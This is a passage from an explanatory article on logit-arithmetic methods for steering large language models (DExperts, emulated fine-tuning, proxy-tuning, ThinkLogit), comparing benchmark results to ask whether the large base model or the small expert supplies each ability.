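It is hard to tell from these experiments whether the base model already had the behaviour or the expert supplied it. The large positive expert was GPT-2 Large itself after about three minutes of training on film reviews. Film reviews don't teach a model to write hopefully about automation, so anything the expert could say on that subject must have come from its original training, which the base model shared. Similarly, GPT-2 Small, the starting point for the small experts, learned from the same web pages as GPT-2 Large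 and is unlikely to know anything about rudeness that the larger model doesn't. The small datasets show that the behaviour was latent in the model that became the expert. It is plausible, though not shown directly, that the steered model had it too.

Three controls could separate the readings:

- **The expert alone.** If the combination does no better than the expert, the base model may have added nothing. If it beats both the expert and the base model, each must have contributed.
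- **Rejection sampling.** Drawing many unsteered texts and keeping those with the attribute estimates p directly. If good texts turn up at a reasonable rate, the base model could already write them. The selection of negative prompts was in effect such a test with 25 attempts, too few to tell a chance of 5 per cent from one in a million.
- **Tasks the expert fails.** A small model can't supply an answer that it doesn't know. If the combination gets it right, the knowledge came from the large model.

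Toxicity and sentiment are poorly suited to the last control because small models handle both. Researchers turned to facts and mathematics, which suit it much better, once instruction-tuned models were available in small and large versions.

### Emulated fine-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues wanted to know what a model learns from pretraining and what from the later training that turns it into an assistant. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, takes the two from models of different sizes:

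log-probability = large base + (small tuned − small base)

This is the DExperts formula with α set to 1. The small tuned model is the expert, and the same model before tuning is the anti-expert. Subtracting the anti-expert's logits from the expert's isolates what tuning changed, so the anti-expert no longer represents anything unwanted.

One of their illustrations is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model understands that the answer should be a place but doesn't know which. The large base model knows the facts but may give the year instead. With invented probabilities, and Beijing as the wrong city, the arithmetic is:

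| Next token | Large base | Small tuned | Small base | Tuned ÷ small base | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.84 |
| Beijing | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.67 | 0.09 |
| 1955 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.125 | 0.06 |

The small tuned model alone would most often say Beijing. Tuning raised the probabilities of both cities by similar factors and lowered the probability of the year, so the ratio favors places over the year but barely favors one city over the other. The choice between the cities therefore depends on the large model's knowledge.

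Mitchell and colleagues tested this on three model families, Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon, with small models of 7 billion parameters and large ones of up to 180 billion. They used 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and GPT-4 judged the answers. On a scale where the small tuned model scores 0 and the large tuned model scores 1, the combination reached nearly 0.7 for factual accuracy. The small tuned model can't account for this gain, since its own score is the zero point.

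Helpfulness, by contrast, improved more in the reverse combination, which adds the effect of tuning a large model to a small base model. Tuning a large model evidently has some effect that a small pair doesn't reproduce.

The factual scores are not very reliable. GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61 per cent of the time on whether an answer contained an error. About half the answers contained one, so guessing would have produced about 50 per cent agreement. Mitchell and colleagues carefully checked 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77 per cent of them.

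They also found that for most tokens, the combination's probabilities barely differ from those of the small tuned model. Large differences occur at a few points, such as the number in a sentence about the calories in a cup of cauliflower. Speculative sampling, with the small tuned model writing the drafts, therefore made generation up to 2.5 times as fast. The pattern also partly supports both readings, because the small tuned model could have written most of the answer alone, but the large model supplied the fact.

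### Proxy-tuning

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024), which has the same first author as DExperts, applied this formula to standard benchmarks and called it proxy-tuning. The base model in the table is Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and the anti-expert is always the untuned 7-billion-parameter version. The experts are 7-billion-parameter versions tuned for chat, trained further on code, or trained on one task. All figures are percentages, and the last column shows results for the 70-billion-parameter model after the same kind of training.

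| Test | Base model | Expert alone | Combination | Large model, trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat: instructions (AlpacaFarm win rate) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Chat: school mathematics (GSM8K) | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Chat: misleading questions (TruthfulQA, multiple choice) | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Chat: misleading questions (TruthfulQA, written answers) | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
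| Code: short functions (CodexEval) | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| Code: data science (DS-1000) | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| Task: trivia (TriviaQA) | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Task: school mathematics (GSM8K) | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |

In a fifth chat test, on hateful prompts from ToxiGen, proxy-tuning cut toxic output from 67.4 per cent to zero, but the expert alone also scored zero. Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed 88 per cent of the gap between the base model and the directly trained one, on average across the chat tests. That figure includes what the expert could already do by itself. By the same calculation, the 7-billion-parameter expert alone closes about 76 per cent of the gap. For the 13-billion-parameter base model, the combination closes 91 per cent and the expert alone about 87.

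The gain over the expert is the better measure of what the large model contributes, and it varies with the task. The gain was clear on trivia, where the combination beat both of its parts and nearly matched direct training. The extra answers must have come from facts that the 70-billion-parameter model had learned and the 7-billion-parameter model had not. On code, the large model contributed almost nothing, and with the 13-billion-parameter base model, the combination did worse than the expert on both tests. Liu and colleagues suggest that more general pretraining no longer helps once a model has specialised.

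The mathematics scores understate what the base model could do. When asked how much a woman earns from her ducks' eggs, the untuned 13-billion-parameter model answered "$16" with no working, while the proxy-tuned version worked through the steps and got the correct answer, $18. In experiments by O'Brien and Lewis, the older 65-billion-parameter LLaMA solved 51 per cent of GSM8K problems when it wrote out its reasoning. A base model of this size therefore has much of the ability, but doesn't show it when given only the question.

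Liu and colleagues' analysis of individual tokens is consistent with this. In the equations within solutions, proxy-tuning raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 before the equals sign, where the model decides what to calculate, and by 0.056 after it. In answers to misleading questions, the words whose probability rose most included "Here", "Additionally" and "While", which affect an answer's style more than its content.

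Other results support the rival reading. The task expert for mathematics had learned its training data's convention of putting four hash signs before the final answer. Over 99.7 per cent of the combination's solutions did the same, although the base model would almost never have done so by itself. Liu and colleagues chose the top token without restricting the choice to the base model's nucleus, so the evidence from familiar tokens doesn't apply to these experiments.

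They also used the method to give GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, facts from news from June 2022 onwards. The expert was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that they had trained further on articles retrieved for the test questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy on these multiple-choice questions rose from 54.2 to 56.5 per cent. The gain is small, but a model can't have latent knowledge of events after its training, so the information almost certainly came from the expert.

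The shift can also transfer between model families. *DExperts* and proxy-tuning require a shared vocabulary, but *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by converting each model's token predictions to byte predictions. It used a tuned and an untuned OLMo 2, each with 1 billion parameters, to steer Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and the combination consistently beat both the Llama model and the small tuned one. The shift is unlikely to consist of corrections specific to OLMo 2, since it worked on a model with different training data and a different vocabulary.

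### ThinkLogit and long reasoning

*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a logit difference could also transfer long reasoning. Politeness and answer formats show up within a few words, but solving a hard problem can take thousands of tokens, in which a model has to try an approach, notice a mistake and go back. The paper's method, ThinkLogit, applies the proxy-tuning formula to a target model, Qwen2.5-32B, that doesn't reason at length. The expert, called the guider, is a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on long solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The anti-expert is the same small model before that training.

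Each model attempted every problem eight times, with up to 8,192 tokens per attempt. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts. The last column shows results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers trained directly on 1,000 long solutions.

| Test | Guider alone | Target alone | ThinkLogit | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 32.9 |
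| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 25.4 |
| AMC 2023 (easier competition) | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 70.0 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 51.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 58.0 |

The combination beat both models on all six tests and closed 45 per cent of the gap to direct training. The science result best helps decide between the two readings. GPQA questions have four options, so the guider's score of 28.9 per cent is barely above guessing, and it can't have supplied the scientific knowledge. Yet adding its logit difference raised the target's score by nearly five points. The guider probably led the target to check its work, since words such as "wait" and "verify", which were rare in the target's own solutions, became common.

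On AIME 2025, by contrast, all of the improvement over the target could have come from the guider. With 30 problems and eight attempts at each, the score of 19.2 per cent is 46 successes out of 240, and the guider alone had 45.

Zhang and colleagues also ran something close to the rejection-sampling control on that test, counting a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. Four attempts with ThinkLogit solved more problems than 16 by the target alone, and the gap grew as the number of attempts rose. If steering had only made the target's occasional successes more frequent, the gap should have begun to narrow. But in 16 attempts, a solution that the target finds once in 100 tries would appear only 15 per cent of the time, so several hundred attempts would be a much stronger test.

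Simpler ways of drawing out long reasoning failed. Inserting "Wait" to make the instruction-tuned version of the target continue mostly made it repeat its conclusion, and showing the target one long worked solution lowered its accuracy. Any ability the target had for long reasoning was harder to draw out than the answer style that a prompt can elicit.

Replacing the guider with a 7-billion-parameter model raised the gain on AIME 2024 from 7.9 to 21.2 points. Zhang and colleagues think this suggests that specific reasoning ability is transferred, but they don't report the larger guider's own score, which would show how much the target added. They also tried a guider that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on a single problem. This guider scored slightly below the target on both AIME tests, yet combining the two raised the target's score by 2.9 points on each. One problem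 is probably too little training to teach the guider new mathematics, which suggests the ability was already latent in the target. But each gain is only seven more successes in 240 attempts and could be chance.

In one published example, the guider gives 100 as the answer to a problem about polynomials, the target gives 55, and the combination reaches the correct answer, 15, after several changes of approach. The combination failed on a geometry problem that required recognizing that a family of line segments touches a common curve. It set up the equations correctly but never reached that insight, and it derived the same conditions in different words for more than 1,000 tokens before guessing.
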